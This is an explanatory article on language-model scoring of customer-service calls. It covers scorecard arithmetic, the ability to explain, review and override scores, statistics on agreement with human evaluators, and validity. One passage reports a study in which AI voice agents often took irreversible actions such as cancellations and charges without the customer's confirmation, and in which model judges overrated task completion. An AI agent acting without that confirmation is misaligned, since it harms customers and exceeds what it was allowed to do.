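# Explaining, Reviewing and Overriding AI Quality Scores in Customer Service

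## How calls and chats are scored by software

Quality monitoring means checking how well customer-service staff handle conversations with customers. A contact center is the department or outside contractor that answers a company's calls and chats. It records these conversations, and someone grades a share of them on a fixed form called a scorecard. Each question on the scorecard is a criterion, such as "Did the agent verify the customer's identity?", and most criteria are answered yes or no. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008), an IBM research report, describes the usual scoring method, in which each yes adds that question's points to a total and the company counts the call as good if the total passes a threshold.

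The agent is the human worker who handles the conversation. (Software that talks to customers itself is an AI agent.) A supervisor runs a team of agents and coaches them. An evaluator listens to a conversation and fills in a blank scorecard. Automated scoring has added the job of reviewer, who checks a score that software has already given. One person may well do all of this in a small center, but evaluating and reviewing are different tasks because a reviewer starts with an existing answer on the screen.

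The scores are used for coaching, and often for more than coaching. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who write from Observe.AI, a company in this business, say that evaluation scores directly influence agents' pay and promotion.

### Why people scored so few conversations

Human evaluators can review only a small share of calls because listening takes time and money. CustomerThink's *Can Your Quality Assurance Team Really Monitor 100% of Calls* allows thirty minutes per evaluation and estimates, with what its author admits are a lot of assumptions, that a supervisor could spend more than a quarter of the working week on evaluations and still cover only 0.6 percent of calls. According to Zweig, Siohan and colleagues (2006) in *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and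 Maximum Entropy*, paying a second person to grade a call at least doubles its cost, so in practice evaluators heard a fraction of a percent of calls.

Other estimates are slightly higher. Google Cloud says manual review often covers under 1 percent of conversations, and Mayilvaghanan's team says it typically covers under 5 percent. Most of these figures come from companies that sell scoring software, and they differ by a factor of nearly ten, but none exceeds a few percent. A common rule of thumb gives a similar share. In *Call Scoring in the Contact Centre*, an article from the software vendor MiaRec, Bezko suggests scoring at least five calls per agent per week, which is at least 2.5 percent for an agent who takes 40 calls a day, five days a week.

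A sample this small is a poor basis for judging one person, since a single bad call out of five can sharply lower an agent's score for the week. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find problems, because evaluators spend most of their time listening to ordinary calls with nothing worth correcting.

### From keywords to language models

The first systems addressed that inefficiency but left the grading to people. Zweig's group at IBM found that simple pattern matching could answer 21 of the 31 questions on a scorecard from the company's own help desk. To check whether the agent had used the closing script, for instance, the program searched the transcript for "thank you for calling", "anything else" and "service request", and any of the three counted as a partial match. The program also used a classifier, a statistical model trained on calls that people had already graded. The classifier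 estimated the probability that a call belonged to the worst fifth from 30 features, including the number of hesitations, the length of the silences and the presence of certain phrases. The program combined the two results, giving the classifier a weight of 0.6, and sorted the calls from worst to best. Evaluators who started with the calls ranked worst found about three times as many bad calls for the same listening effort as they would have by choosing calls at random.

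Keyword rules are still used for criteria with fixed wording. Bezko gives the example of the notice that a call is being recorded. A rule for it needs a list of every phrasing an agent might use, or a search expression such as "call NEAR (recorded OR monitored)", and somebody has to keep that list up to date. Keyword rules can't determine whether the agent was friendly and professional.

Two years after the first IBM system, Park trained a separate classifier for each question on an automotive company's scorecard. The classifiers used 20 features, including silences longer than five seconds, filler words such as "umm", and the call's sections (greeting, question, resolution, closing). The system correctly sorted 72.7 percent of 77 test calls into good and bad, a modest result given that evaluators had rated 70 percent of the training calls good. Park acknowledged that a transcript cannot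 show whether the agent documented the customer's information accurately in the service database, which was one of the company's criteria.

Each of those classifiers needed graded calls to learn from, so a new criterion meant new training data. Language models removed this step, because a manager can write the criterion in ordinary language and the model applies it to the transcript. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, added this to its contact-center product at the end of 2024. *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024) describes software that can fill in and submit evaluations for any or all of an agent's conversations. Automatic submission is a bigger change than the better reading of transcripts. The IBM software of 2006 chose calls for a person to hear, whereas current software can put a finished score on an agent's record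 before anyone has listened to the call.

Price is no longer much of an obstacle to scoring every call. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, tested 22 models on calls from Dialpad, the communications company where they work. Thirteen were ordinary language models and nine were "decision models", a newer type that returns one of a set of allowed answers with a probability for each and writes no prose. At list prices of November 2026, the commercial models they priced for these tasks cost between $0.09 and $1.73 per thousand requests, with the decision models at the lower end. A scorecard of ten criteria, with one request for each, therefore costs about a tenth of a cent to two cents per call, excluding transcription. That is far less than the cost of half an hour of a supervisor's time, which makes it tempting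 to score everything.

### From the recording to the dashboard

An invented call illustrates the steps. A customer has lost a bank card and wants a new one sent by courier, for which the bank charges twelve pounds. The scorecard has five criteria and a pass mark of 80.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Agent verified the customer's identity | 30 |
| Agent disclosed the fee | 25 |
| Agent resolved the problem | 25 |
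| Agent showed empathy | 10 |
| Agent closed the call properly | 10 |

The agent does all five things. She asks for a date of birth and a security word, sympathizes about the lost card, tells the customer "that's twelve pounds for the courier", orders the card and closes politely. An evaluator who heard the call would give her 100.

**Recording and selection.** The phone system stores the audio with the agent's name and the call's time and length. Managers set the rules that then determine which scorecard, if any, applies. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces new criteria to automatically select relevant contacts* (2025) gives the example of scoring only incoming contacts that had no connection problems and went to agents in a particular department.

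Speech recognition software converts the audio to text and attaches a time to each word. The times can be used to measure silences and, later, to find the exact moment an answer is based on. Chats are already text, so they skip this step. On the invented call, the line is poor for a second or two, and the software transcribes the agent's sentence about the fee as "that's well found for the courier".

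Scoring software has to identify who said what. Park gives the example of the word "appreciate" near the end of a call, which may suggest that the problem was solved if the customer said it, but not if the agent did. Internet telephony can record the agent and the caller on separate audio channels, so telling them apart takes almost no extra work. When both voices share one channel, software has to split the audio into segments and group those that sound like the same person.

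**Removing personal data.** Another program replaces names, card numbers and similar details with placeholders. Laskar and colleagues, for example, worked on calls with the personal information already removed. Removing these details protects the customer but limits what the scorer can assess. From a cleaned transcript of the lost-card call, it can check that the agent asked for a date of birth and that the customer gave one, but not whether the date matched the bank's file.

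**Putting the criteria to the model.** The model receives the transcript, the question and the list of allowed answers, as in the template Laskar and colleagues print for their yes-or-no criteria. The criterion usually needs instructions as well. For the fee, they might say to answer "yes" if the agent stated the amount before the customer agreed to pay it, and "not applicable" if there was no fee. The model doesn't score every criterion. Amazon's product can fill in certain answers from measurements, such as signs that an agent is avoiding calls, and other products limit how many questions AI can score. Genesys' *Create and publish an evaluation form* allows up to 200 questions on a scorecard but AI scoring on only 20 of them, so people or simpler rules must score the rest of a long form.

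**The answer and its support.** For each criterion, the scorer returns an answer, usually with a sentence or two of reasoning and an evidence quote, the passage of the conversation meant to support the answer. Ema's *Understanding QA Scores and Scorecards* documents a product in which the user reads the reasoning and then opens a separate panel to see the transcript passage. Many systems also give a confidence level, which is the probability the scorer assigns to its own answer, and a coaching note on what the agent did well and should improve. On the lost-card call, the scorer marks four criteria as met. It answers "no" for the fee, explains that the agent arranged a courier without mentioning a charge, and cites the garbled line at 4 minutes 12 seconds.

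**Weighting and display.** The points add up to 75, five short of the pass mark, so the call appears on the supervisor's dashboard as a fail. The dashboard also combines results from many calls so managers can compare agents and teams over time. Bezko estimates that transcription takes a few minutes and scoring takes seconds, so the result may appear before the agent finishes her next call.

Her score of 75 includes one false fail, meaning that the software marked a criterion as failed when she had met it. The opposite error, a false pass, would have raised her score, so she would have had no reason to mention it.

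Companies now apply the same scorecards to AI agents. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions* (2026) gives the example of scoring whether the AI agent resolved all of the customer's issues.

### How the answers become a total

The score for the lost-card call was simple to add up because all five criteria applied and none had special rules. Real scorecards have criteria that don't apply to every call and criteria with special rules, and these can change a score more than any single answer does.

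The formula in Genesys' *Evaluation form weights* is typical. The scorecard divides into groups of questions. If group *g* has weight *w*, the agent earned *e* points in it and could have earned *m*, then

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_g w_g\, e_g}{\sum_g w_g\, m_g}$$

A group worth 10 points with a weight of 3 counts as much as a group worth 30 points with a weight of 1. Other schemes are variations on this one. In 2026 Amazon added points-based scoring to its older method, in which question weights had to total 100 percent. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) illustrates the new method with 40 points for resolving the problem, 20 for compliance and 10 for a greeting. An agent who forgets only the greeting earns 60 points out of 70, or about 86 percent. Managers can also award bonus points, which can raise a score above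 100 percent.

A "not applicable" answer removes the question from both the points earned and the points possible. Bezko gives the example of a criterion that checks whether the agent asked for the caller's name, on a call where the caller had opened by giving it. Dropping the question seems fair there, but it gives every remaining question more weight. Suppose the agent on the lost-card call had verified the customer's identity and solved the problem but shown no empathy and botched the closing. If she had also disclosed the fee, she would have 80 points out of 100 and would just pass. If the bank had waived the fee and the criterion had been dropped, the same conduct would earn 55 out of 75, or 73 percent, and she would fail.

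"Not applicable" also differs from "none of these". On a question that allows several answers, Amazon's product gives no points for "none of the options" but still counts the question's points in the denominator, according to AWS's documentation. An automated scorer that confuses the two answers changes the total score even if it is right about what happened on the call.

Forms can also include critical criteria, which cover failures that a company regards as unforgivable, such as skipping the identity check or a legally required disclosure. In NICE's *Evaluating an Interaction*, the manual for another widely sold product, a wrong answer on one critical question sets the score for the whole form to zero. Amazon lets managers choose whether such a failure sets the score to zero for a section or for the whole form; either way, the possible points stay the same. In Webex, an agent who scores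 below a set percentage in an important section, such as compliance, fails the evaluation.

The lost-card call met the other four criteria, so its score depends on how the scorer answers the fee question and what kind of question the company has made it.

| Fee criterion | Earned | Possible | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 100 | 100 | 100% | Pass |
| Not applicable | 75 | 75 | 100% | Pass |
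| Failed | 75 | 100 | 75% | Fail |
| Failed, and critical | 0 | 100 | 0% | Fail |

A fee disclosure is the sort of criterion a bank would make critical. If it did, two misheard words would be enough to fail the agent on the whole call. Companies attach the heaviest penalties to the criteria where a real failure would hurt them most, so a false fail on those criteria also hurts the agent most.

### Explainable, reviewable, overrideable

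Three properties of the scoring system determine what the agent on the lost-card call can do about her score of 75. Product descriptions tend not to distinguish these properties.

A score is *explainable* if someone can see why it came out as it did. In the example, the agent can open the scorecard, see that she lost 25 points on the fee criterion, and read the reason and the evidence quote, so she knows what to dispute. If she saw only "75%", she would have to guess which of the five criteria had lowered her score.

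A score is *reviewable* if someone can check it against the conversation. A transcript is not enough for this, because it may contain the error that misled the scorer. A reviewer who reads "that's well found for the courier" will also find no fee and will agree with the score. Listening to the audio at 4 minutes 12 seconds settles the question, provided that the company has kept the recording and the reviewer can play it.

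A score is *overrideable* if someone can change it and the change takes effect. A full override changes the no to a yes, the total from 75 to 100 and the fail to a pass, and updates whatever the company had based on the old score. If the supervisor listens to the call, agrees with the agent and types a comment saying so, but the 75 stays in the agent's monthly average, the score has not been overridden.

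Some systems have only some of these properties. A decision model of the kind that Laskar's team tested returns an answer and a probability but no reason, though a reviewer with the recording can still check the answer. The IBM software of 2006 was easy to review because its screen linked every call to the audio and to a pre-filled form that the evaluator could correct. However, the larger share of the score it used for ranking came from a classifier that did not answer any of the form's questions, so correcting an answer did not change that share. A system can also give an agent an excellent explanation but no way to get the score changed.

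Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* describes scoring in British call centers, drawing on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives at eight centers in telecommunications and finance. Workers there could not see the scoring criteria, and some reported unexplained drops in their scores. In some centers, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but in others such a review was hard to get. Even where agents could ask for a review, they could hardly argue that they had met criteria they did not know, and many managers seemed to have only a limited grasp of how the software worked.

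In Amazon's Contact Lens, an automated evaluation cannot override one that a person has submitted. If a person's evaluation already exists, the automated one fails and administrators can see a notice of the failure, according to AWS's *Create a rule in Contact Lens that submits an automated evaluation*. This does not necessarily mean that a person can change a score the software gave first, which is what an agent wrongly failed by the software would need.

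### Co-op Legal Services

In October 2026 the Guardian reported that a British employer, Co-op Legal Services, had introduced such a system over the preceding months. The company advises customers on wills, probate and inheritance, and many callers have just lost a relative. N1's *Promatraju vas. Bilježe apsolutno svaku riječ*, a detailed account of the Guardian's story in Croatian, describes software based on an OpenAI model that records and analyzes the calls and gives them percentage scores. It assesses more than 50 elements of each call and shows managers which criteria the adviser met. Managers use the results to analyze how staff perform. The system covered a few dozen employees, and part of its purpose was to find ways for them to sell more.

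One employee, who spoke anonymously, called the monitoring oppressive and dystopian, objecting more to its extent than to its accuracy. The employee contrasted a manager occasionally listening to a call to check that staff follow the rules with software monitoring every word for hours a day, and said the software creates a feeling of distrust. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union objected that unaccountable computer systems should not be people's bosses. Hayfa Mohdzaini of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human-resources staff, was more detached, remarking that the office increasingly resembles a factory because feedback on people's work can now be more structured.

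The Co-op rejected the criticism. It said the AI is a key part of its quality assurance and helps clients get consistently expert and empathetic advice. It also said the software only assists managers and makes no decisions.

That reply answers Chadfield better than it answers the employee, whose objection would stand even if a manager made every decision. A manager who receives 50 results with three marked as failed will probably raise those three at the next meeting. If one is a false fail, the manager's authority helps the adviser only if somebody checks the recording. N1 reports that managers see results for each criterion, so they can tell where a score lost points. Neither the complaint nor the company's reply covers whether advisers can see this too, or what happens to the percentage when an adviser is right to dispute a result.

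## How closely automated scores match human evaluators

Anyone can settle the dispute over the lost-card call by playing the recording. Criteria such as empathy are harder to judge. Two experienced evaluators can hear the same call and disagree about whether the agent showed empathy, and no software can match both of them. An automated scorer's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often human evaluators agree with each other.

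### How often evaluators agree with each other

In *Probing the Depths of Language Models’ Contact-Center Knowledge for Quality Assurance*, Ingle, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) at Observe.AI had seven specialists in contact-center quality answer 50 yes-or-no questions about each of 100 English calls. For each question, the specialists first listed the relevant evidence from the conversation, then summarized what it showed, and only then answered. At least five of the seven gave the same answer for 3,061 of the 5,000 question-call pairs, or 61 percent.

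That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because seven yes-or-no answers always produce a majority of at least four. The specialists did better than chance, since seven coin tosses would produce five or more matching results 45 percent of the time. But if all seven specialists answered every question, the other 1,939 pairs, almost two in five, split four to three, and one person in the majority changing their answer would have reversed the result.

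Research on medical phone lines has found similar results. In the Netherlands, triage nurses decide by phone how urgently a caller needs care outside office hours. In *Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017), trained raters scored 114 of these calls on 24 items, using a five-point scale. The raters had an average of five and a half years' experience in this kind of work. Two raters from outside the nurse's own organization gave exactly the same score 45 percent of the time and came within a point 73 percent of the time. When raters scored some of the same calls again four weeks later, they matched their own earlier scores only 55 percent of the time.

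Exact matches are harder to reach on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, so these percentages aren't comparable with Ingle's. Exact agreement was 52 percent on medical items and 39 percent on communication items. It fell to 25 percent on whether the nurse paid attention to the caller's experience, the item closest to "agent showed empathy".

The fairest way to test an automated scorer is to check whether it agrees with human raters as closely as they agree with each other on the same conversations. Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Google, outside customer service, in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*. Participants worked on group tasks in a chat with AI teammates, and two expert raters scored how well each participant resolved conflicts and managed the project. The automated scorer agreed with the experts about as well as the experts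 agreed with each other. However, the researchers did more to bring its ratings in line with the experts' than companies usually do. They ran the model 20 times on each of the participant's turns and then fitted the final ratings to the experts' scores.

### What 90 percent agreement can mean

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the scorer and the evaluator match. It can be high even when the scorer is nearly useless. Suppose a company scores 1,000 calls on one criterion, which agents met on 950 calls and failed on 50. The scorer is right on 90 percent of the calls in each group.

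| | Scorer answers "pass" | Scorer answers "fail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent met the criterion | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Agent failed the criterion | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The scorer correctly passes 855 calls and correctly fails 45, so raw agreement is 90 percent. But 95 of its 140 fails are false, so an agent who gets a fail has probably done nothing wrong.

*Recall* is the share of real fails that the scorer finds, here 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. *Precision* is the share of the scorer's fails that are real, here 45 out of 140, or 32 percent. A company worried about missed disclosures will care most about recall, while the agents will care most about precision. Precision is low here because passes outnumber real fails 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the passes produces more false fails than there are real ones.

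Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the matches that would occur by chance. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in symbols is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if the two sides answered independently, each at its own usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than guessing. In the example, the scorer passes 86 percent of calls and the evaluator passes 95 percent. By chance, both would pass a call 0.86 × 0.95 = 81.7 percent of the time and both would fail it 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.7 percent of the time, which makes $p_e$ 0.824. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or about 0.43. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*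 (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts ask for 0.80.

The same scorer looks very different on criteria with different pass rates.

| Agents who met the criterion | Raw agreement | False fails as a share of all fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 90% | 31% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 90% | 68% | 0.43 |
| 99% | 90% | 92% | 0.14 |

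On many criteria, the answers are skewed toward yes or no. Ingle's group published the answers to ten sample questions. "Did the agent properly acknowledge customer inquiry?" had 98 yeses and two noes, while the question of whether the agent had offered an approved assuring statement had 98 noes and two yeses.

In the 1,000-call example, software that passed every call without reading the transcript would reach 95 percent agreement, five points more than the scorer that finds nine-tenths of the real fails, but its kappa would be zero. Something similar happened when Gareta (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human in Speech Analysis?*, tested a language model on 88 Spanish calls from the insurer Generali, which used a 24-item form. Even after attempts to improve it, the model consistently failed to predict the less common answer.

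Critics of kappa object that it falls when one answer is very common, even if the scorer's error rates stay the same, as the table shows. For this reason *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study in which most of the labels were "correct", also reports an adjusted kappa. For yes-or-no answers, the adjusted version is twice the raw agreement minus one. That gives the scorer in the example 0.80, but it gives the software that passes everything 0.90. The adjustment removes the penalty for skew, but it also means that a scorer that never finds a fail can still score highly. For a score that can affect someone's pay, precision and recall on the fails are more useful than either kappa, because they measure the harmful errors, which are wrong fails and missed fails.

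### From 2024 to 2026

Research papers often report macro F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rare answer counts as much as the common one. The scorer in the 1,000-call example has a macro F1 of 71 percent, compared with 49 percent for the software that passes everything.

Ingle's group used this measure to test eight language models, which followed the specialists' procedure of evidence, synthesis and answer. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 75.48 percent, and the smallest, Gemma-2B, reached 54.17 percent. These models are now well out of date, but the experiments on improving a scorer are still of interest.

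One improvement was to have a large model write an evaluation plan that broke each question into simpler checks before scoring began. For "did the agent demonstrate active listening?", the plan was to check that the agent avoided interrupting, acknowledged the customer's concerns and gave relevant replies. With such plans, a small model, Phi-3-mini, rose from 62.91 to 67.99 percent. It rose to 81.86 percent after the researchers also fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the large model's answers and reasoning for 780 other questions. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the final training settings by their results on the test data.

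A manager can also read and correct a plan once, before the software applies it to thousands of calls. Much of the disagreement between evaluators probably comes from questions that leave each of them to decide what active listening is, which a plan defines in advance.

The group then tested which parts of the training mattered. Leaving out the plan lowered performance by about three points. Leaving out the evidence, so that the model learned to write only the synthesis and the answer, lowered it by just 0.28 points. The researchers still recommend keeping the evidence because they expect it to help people understand and trust the answers. That is reasonable, but the result means that a scorer can give nearly the same answers whether or not it lists its evidence first. Some kind of reasoning does seem to help. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues,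 2024) found that models labeled conversations more accurately if they had to justify the label before giving it.

Observe.AI's researchers calculated all of their macro F1 figures using only the 3,061 pairs where at least five specialists agreed. Leaving out the other pairs is understandable because they had no clear right answer, but it means the figures don't show how well the models handle hard cases. A company's scorer has to answer those too, and agents are presumably most likely to dispute them.

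In November 2026, Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad tested 22 models on 1,036 questions about service quality, drawn from 187 calls. They also tested them on 2,938 questions about whether the agent had carried out a required step, such as verifying the caller's identity, drawn from 263 calls. The best model on the quality questions got 88.1 percent right, and the best on the procedural questions got 87.5 percent. The lowest scores were 73.0 percent on quality and 74.7 percent on procedure. Most of the models were cheap enough to run on every call, so the strongest models available might do better.

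Twelve of the 22 models scored between 85 and 88.1 percent on the quality questions, although they came from several companies and varied greatly in size. Their scores may be this close because some of the remaining errors are in the answer key, which consisted of labels already stored in operational systems. Laskar's team acknowledges that the process that produced those labels is undocumented, so 88 percent can't be treated as a rate of agreement with trained evaluators. There is also no figure for how often two people would have agreed on these questions.

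Qwen-3.8-27B, the best model on the quality questions, had an accuracy and macro F1 of 88.1 percent on them. On procedural steps, its accuracy was 87.2 percent but its macro F1 was only 81.3 percent, because it did worse on the less common answer. Looking only at accuracy would hide this weakness, which matters because procedural steps look easy to score but often have legal consequences.

Accuracy was higher where the models were confident. Three of the decision models were right 91 to 96 percent of the time on these two tasks when they gave their answer a probability of at least 0.9. A company could use these probabilities to choose which answers people should check, though some confident answers would still be wrong. The share of answers that reach the threshold also varies by task. When four of the decision models had to pick the outcome of a call from 30 labels, only 14 to 28 percent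 of their answers reached 0.9.

In two other tasks, the decision models also often failed to answer "none" when no option was correct. The first task was to match a customer's request to a list of intents, such as a billing question. When nothing on the list fitted, eight of the nine models detected this only 6 to 27 percent of the time, while the ninth, Gemini-Decision-1, did so 87 percent of the time. The second task was to choose which of three help articles answered the customer's question. When none did, three of the leading decision models answered "none" in 26 to 49 percent of cases.

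The quality and procedural questions allowed only "yes" or "no", so the study doesn't show whether the same pattern occurs with scorecards. If it does, a scorer would tend to answer "no" instead of "not applicable" when asked about a fee disclosure on a call that involved no fee. A company can test this cheaply by running the scorer on calls where a criterion clearly doesn't apply.

### Where people and models diverge

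Agreement between human and automated scores varies far more between criteria than between good models. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations in which AI voice agents served telecom and retail customers. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a customer-service software company. The human annotators and the models used the same written definitions, and the annotators needed about half an hour per conversation. The table shows average scores on four measures, where 1 is best. The human figures come from one of the three annotators.

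| Measure | Telecom, human | Telecom, GPT-5 | Retail, human | Retail, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: fewest possible turns divided by actual turns | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Share of necessary clarifications the AI agent asked for | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Share of tasks completed after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Share of irreversible actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

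Human and model scores were fairly close on efficiency and clarifications. The models gave much higher scores than people did for whether the AI agent had achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. In telecom, GPT-5's average score was six times the human average.

On irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, the gap was reversed, and the models gave the agents lower safety scores than people did. Singh's team describes people as stricter about safety, but by the team's own definition a high score means a safer agent. The researchers' explanation is plausible. When a customer has a locked SIM card, the safe action is to transfer the call to a person, but the models sometimes gave credit for that and sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the job. An evaluator who knows the business can tell a safe transfer from an unfinished job even when the written definition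 is vague.

People and models can give similar average scores while disagreeing about individual conversations. If a person passes the first 50 of 100 calls and fails the rest, and a model does the reverse, both have a pass rate of 50 percent but they disagree on every call. The Sprinklr comparison uses ratios of averages, as its authors point out, so it can show that a model is too lenient or too harsh overall but not how often it is right. Only agreement on single conversations is relevant to an agent disputing one score.

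The human annotators also disagreed with each other, and not always on the same measures. In one set of telecom conversations, the three annotators counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns, respectively, for the AI agent to recover from an error. A company could correct a model that is consistently too harsh by adjusting its scores, but this won't work for a measure on which people differ this much, because there is no stable human score to adjust to.

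### Testing a claim of "over 90 percent"

If a vendor advertises "over 90 percent agreement" with human evaluators, the claim could be true, given the best results at Dialpad, especially if the criteria are simple. But most of the fails the software gives could still be wrong, as in the 1,000-call example.

A buyer who is told that a scorer agrees with human evaluators 90 percent of the time should first find out how often agents pass. If they pass 95 percent of the time, software that passed every call would have 95 percent agreement. The buyer should then ask what share of the calls the scorer fails are real fails (its precision). Out of 1,000 calls at that pass rate, 950 are good and 50 are real fails. To find 45 of those 50 and be right in nine out of ten of the fails it gives, the scorer could wrongly fail only five good calls, or one in 190, which is a far higher standard than 90 percent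 agreement.

An average over the whole form can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. If a scorer matches evaluators 98 percent of the time on nine simple criteria and 60 percent of the time on empathy, its average is about 94 percent.

High agreement on single criteria also doesn't mean that most scorecards are entirely correct. If a form has ten criteria and the scorer has an independent 90 percent chance of being right on each, all ten answers will be correct on 0.9¹⁰ of calls, or about 35 percent. The average call would contain one error, or five on a form with 50 elements, slightly fewer than Co-op Legal Services uses. Many of these errors won't move a call across the pass mark, and some will cancel out in the total. Real errors also tend to cluster, since one bad transcript can spoil several answers, so more calls will be entirely correct than the calculation implies, and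 the rest will contain more errors on average. But even if the vendor's claim is true, an agent who reads her scorecards carefully will regularly find mistakes.

The source of the human answers also matters. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.93 on 12,980 records that people had labeled. The tasks mostly involved sorting conversations by what the customer wanted rather than judging how well an agent behaved. Each record was labeled by only one of the four annotators, so the data can't show how often a second person would have given the same label. The authors acknowledge this and recommend overlapping labels in future.

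A vendor could answer most of these questions by providing the four counts from the 1,000-call table for each criterion, using the buyer's own calls, including those on which evaluators disagreed.

### Agreement and validity

All of this concerns whether software gives the same scores as people would. Whether those scores measure good service is a separate question, which researchers call validity. If evaluators' scores don't show whether customers got their problems solved, automated scores that match them perfectly won't show it either.

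Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, demonstrated this at Amazon with simulated customers and AI agents, using retail and airline tasks in which the system's database largely determines whether the task succeeded. Three people rated 150 of the conversations on several measures, including satisfaction. Two language models' satisfaction ratings correlated with theirs at 0.85 and 0.83, about the same as the 0.85 between the people themselves, so the models met the usual standard.

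Of the conversations that people rated as satisfactory, 57.5 percent failed to complete the customer's task, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so a good rating did not predict success. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness did not predict it either. One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task still got 4.6 out of 7.

An automated judge with a different design did much better. It had access to the customer's goal and the AI agent's actions in the company's systems, and it was instructed to prioritize task resolution and company policy. Of the conversations it approved, 20 percent had failed, compared with 40 percent of all conversations in that larger set. A second judge, which was given only the dialogue and rated how the conversation felt, did little better than chance. The authors conclude that access to evidence matters more than the model's capability.

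The people in this study were readers, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that the refund had never arrived. The lesson about evidence probably still applies to human agents. A scorer that rates "agent resolved the problem" from the transcript of the lost-card call, without access to the bank's order system, is measuring whether the agent sounded as if she had resolved it.

The Amazon study is also relevant to dashboards that rank people. Across 25 versions of the AI agents, the better judge's ranking correlated closely (0.94) with the ranking by actual success. But when two versions were nearly equal, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for pairs that were far apart. Human agents on the same team, with the same training and scripts, may well be closer in performance than a strong model and a weak one, so small differences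 between their average scores deserve little weight.

For human agents, most of the evidence on validity concerns customer satisfaction and comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The oldest study, Monger's *Call Monitoring Isn't Enough* (2004), compared evaluators' scores with callers' own ratings over five months at a center with 2,000 agents. Seven of the 17 items on the evaluators' form had a direct counterpart in the callers' ratings. Evaluators' scores had virtually no relationship to callers' ratings, apart from a weak one for tone and interest in helping. Monger was president of the firm that did the research, and the firm specialized in surveying callers.

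Later reports also find that quality scores often don't correlate with customer satisfaction. In *The QA Paradox*, a guest post from the vendor MiaRec, Ortiz quotes an analyst at CMP Research who rarely finds a meaningful correlation between the two among clients. At one company the correlation was slightly negative. SQM Group's *Are Call Center QA Programs Broken?* reports that for 81 percent of agents, quality scores don't correlate with satisfaction or with solving the problem on the first call.

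Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Ortiz reports that at one MiaRec customer, 31 percent of calls that passed the quality check ended with a dissatisfied customer. Without the same figure for calls that failed, we can't tell whether dissatisfaction was less common among calls that passed. COPC's *Improve Your Customer Experience*, a white paper from a consultancy, describes centers with quality scores in the 90s and satisfaction in the 60s or 70s. This gap doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because they could still rise and fall together. Monger observes that most quality scores fall in the top ten points of the scale, and so little variation can make a real connection with satisfaction hard to detect.

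A scorecard can be sound even if its scores are only weakly linked to customer satisfaction. Customers may be unhappy about a price or policy that the agent can't change, and it would be unfair to mark her down for it. Some criteria also serve other purposes, such as verifying the customer's identity to protect the account, which the bank would want its agents to do even if it annoyed callers. The weak link is a bigger problem for criteria such as empathy, whose main purpose is to improve the customer's experience. Evaluators also find those criteria the hardest to score consistently.

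The center in Monger's study responded by cutting its form to eight objective items. Evaluators could then score six calls an hour instead of four, which Monger estimated would save $910,000 a year. She recommended asking callers about the items it had cut.

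## Why automated scores go wrong

The agent on the lost-card call failed because speech recognition software got two words wrong. A better scoring model might not have helped her, because the fee was already missing from the transcript the model received. Other errors come from the scorecard, the model itself or the way agents respond to their scores. Fixing one of these causes usually does little about the others, so a company has to find out where its errors come from before it pays to fix them.

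### Errors in the transcript

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report a rate of 11.2 percent for Observe.AI's system, which transcribed the calls for their study of fairness in automated scoring. At that rate, the transcript of a 2,000-word call contains about 224 errors.

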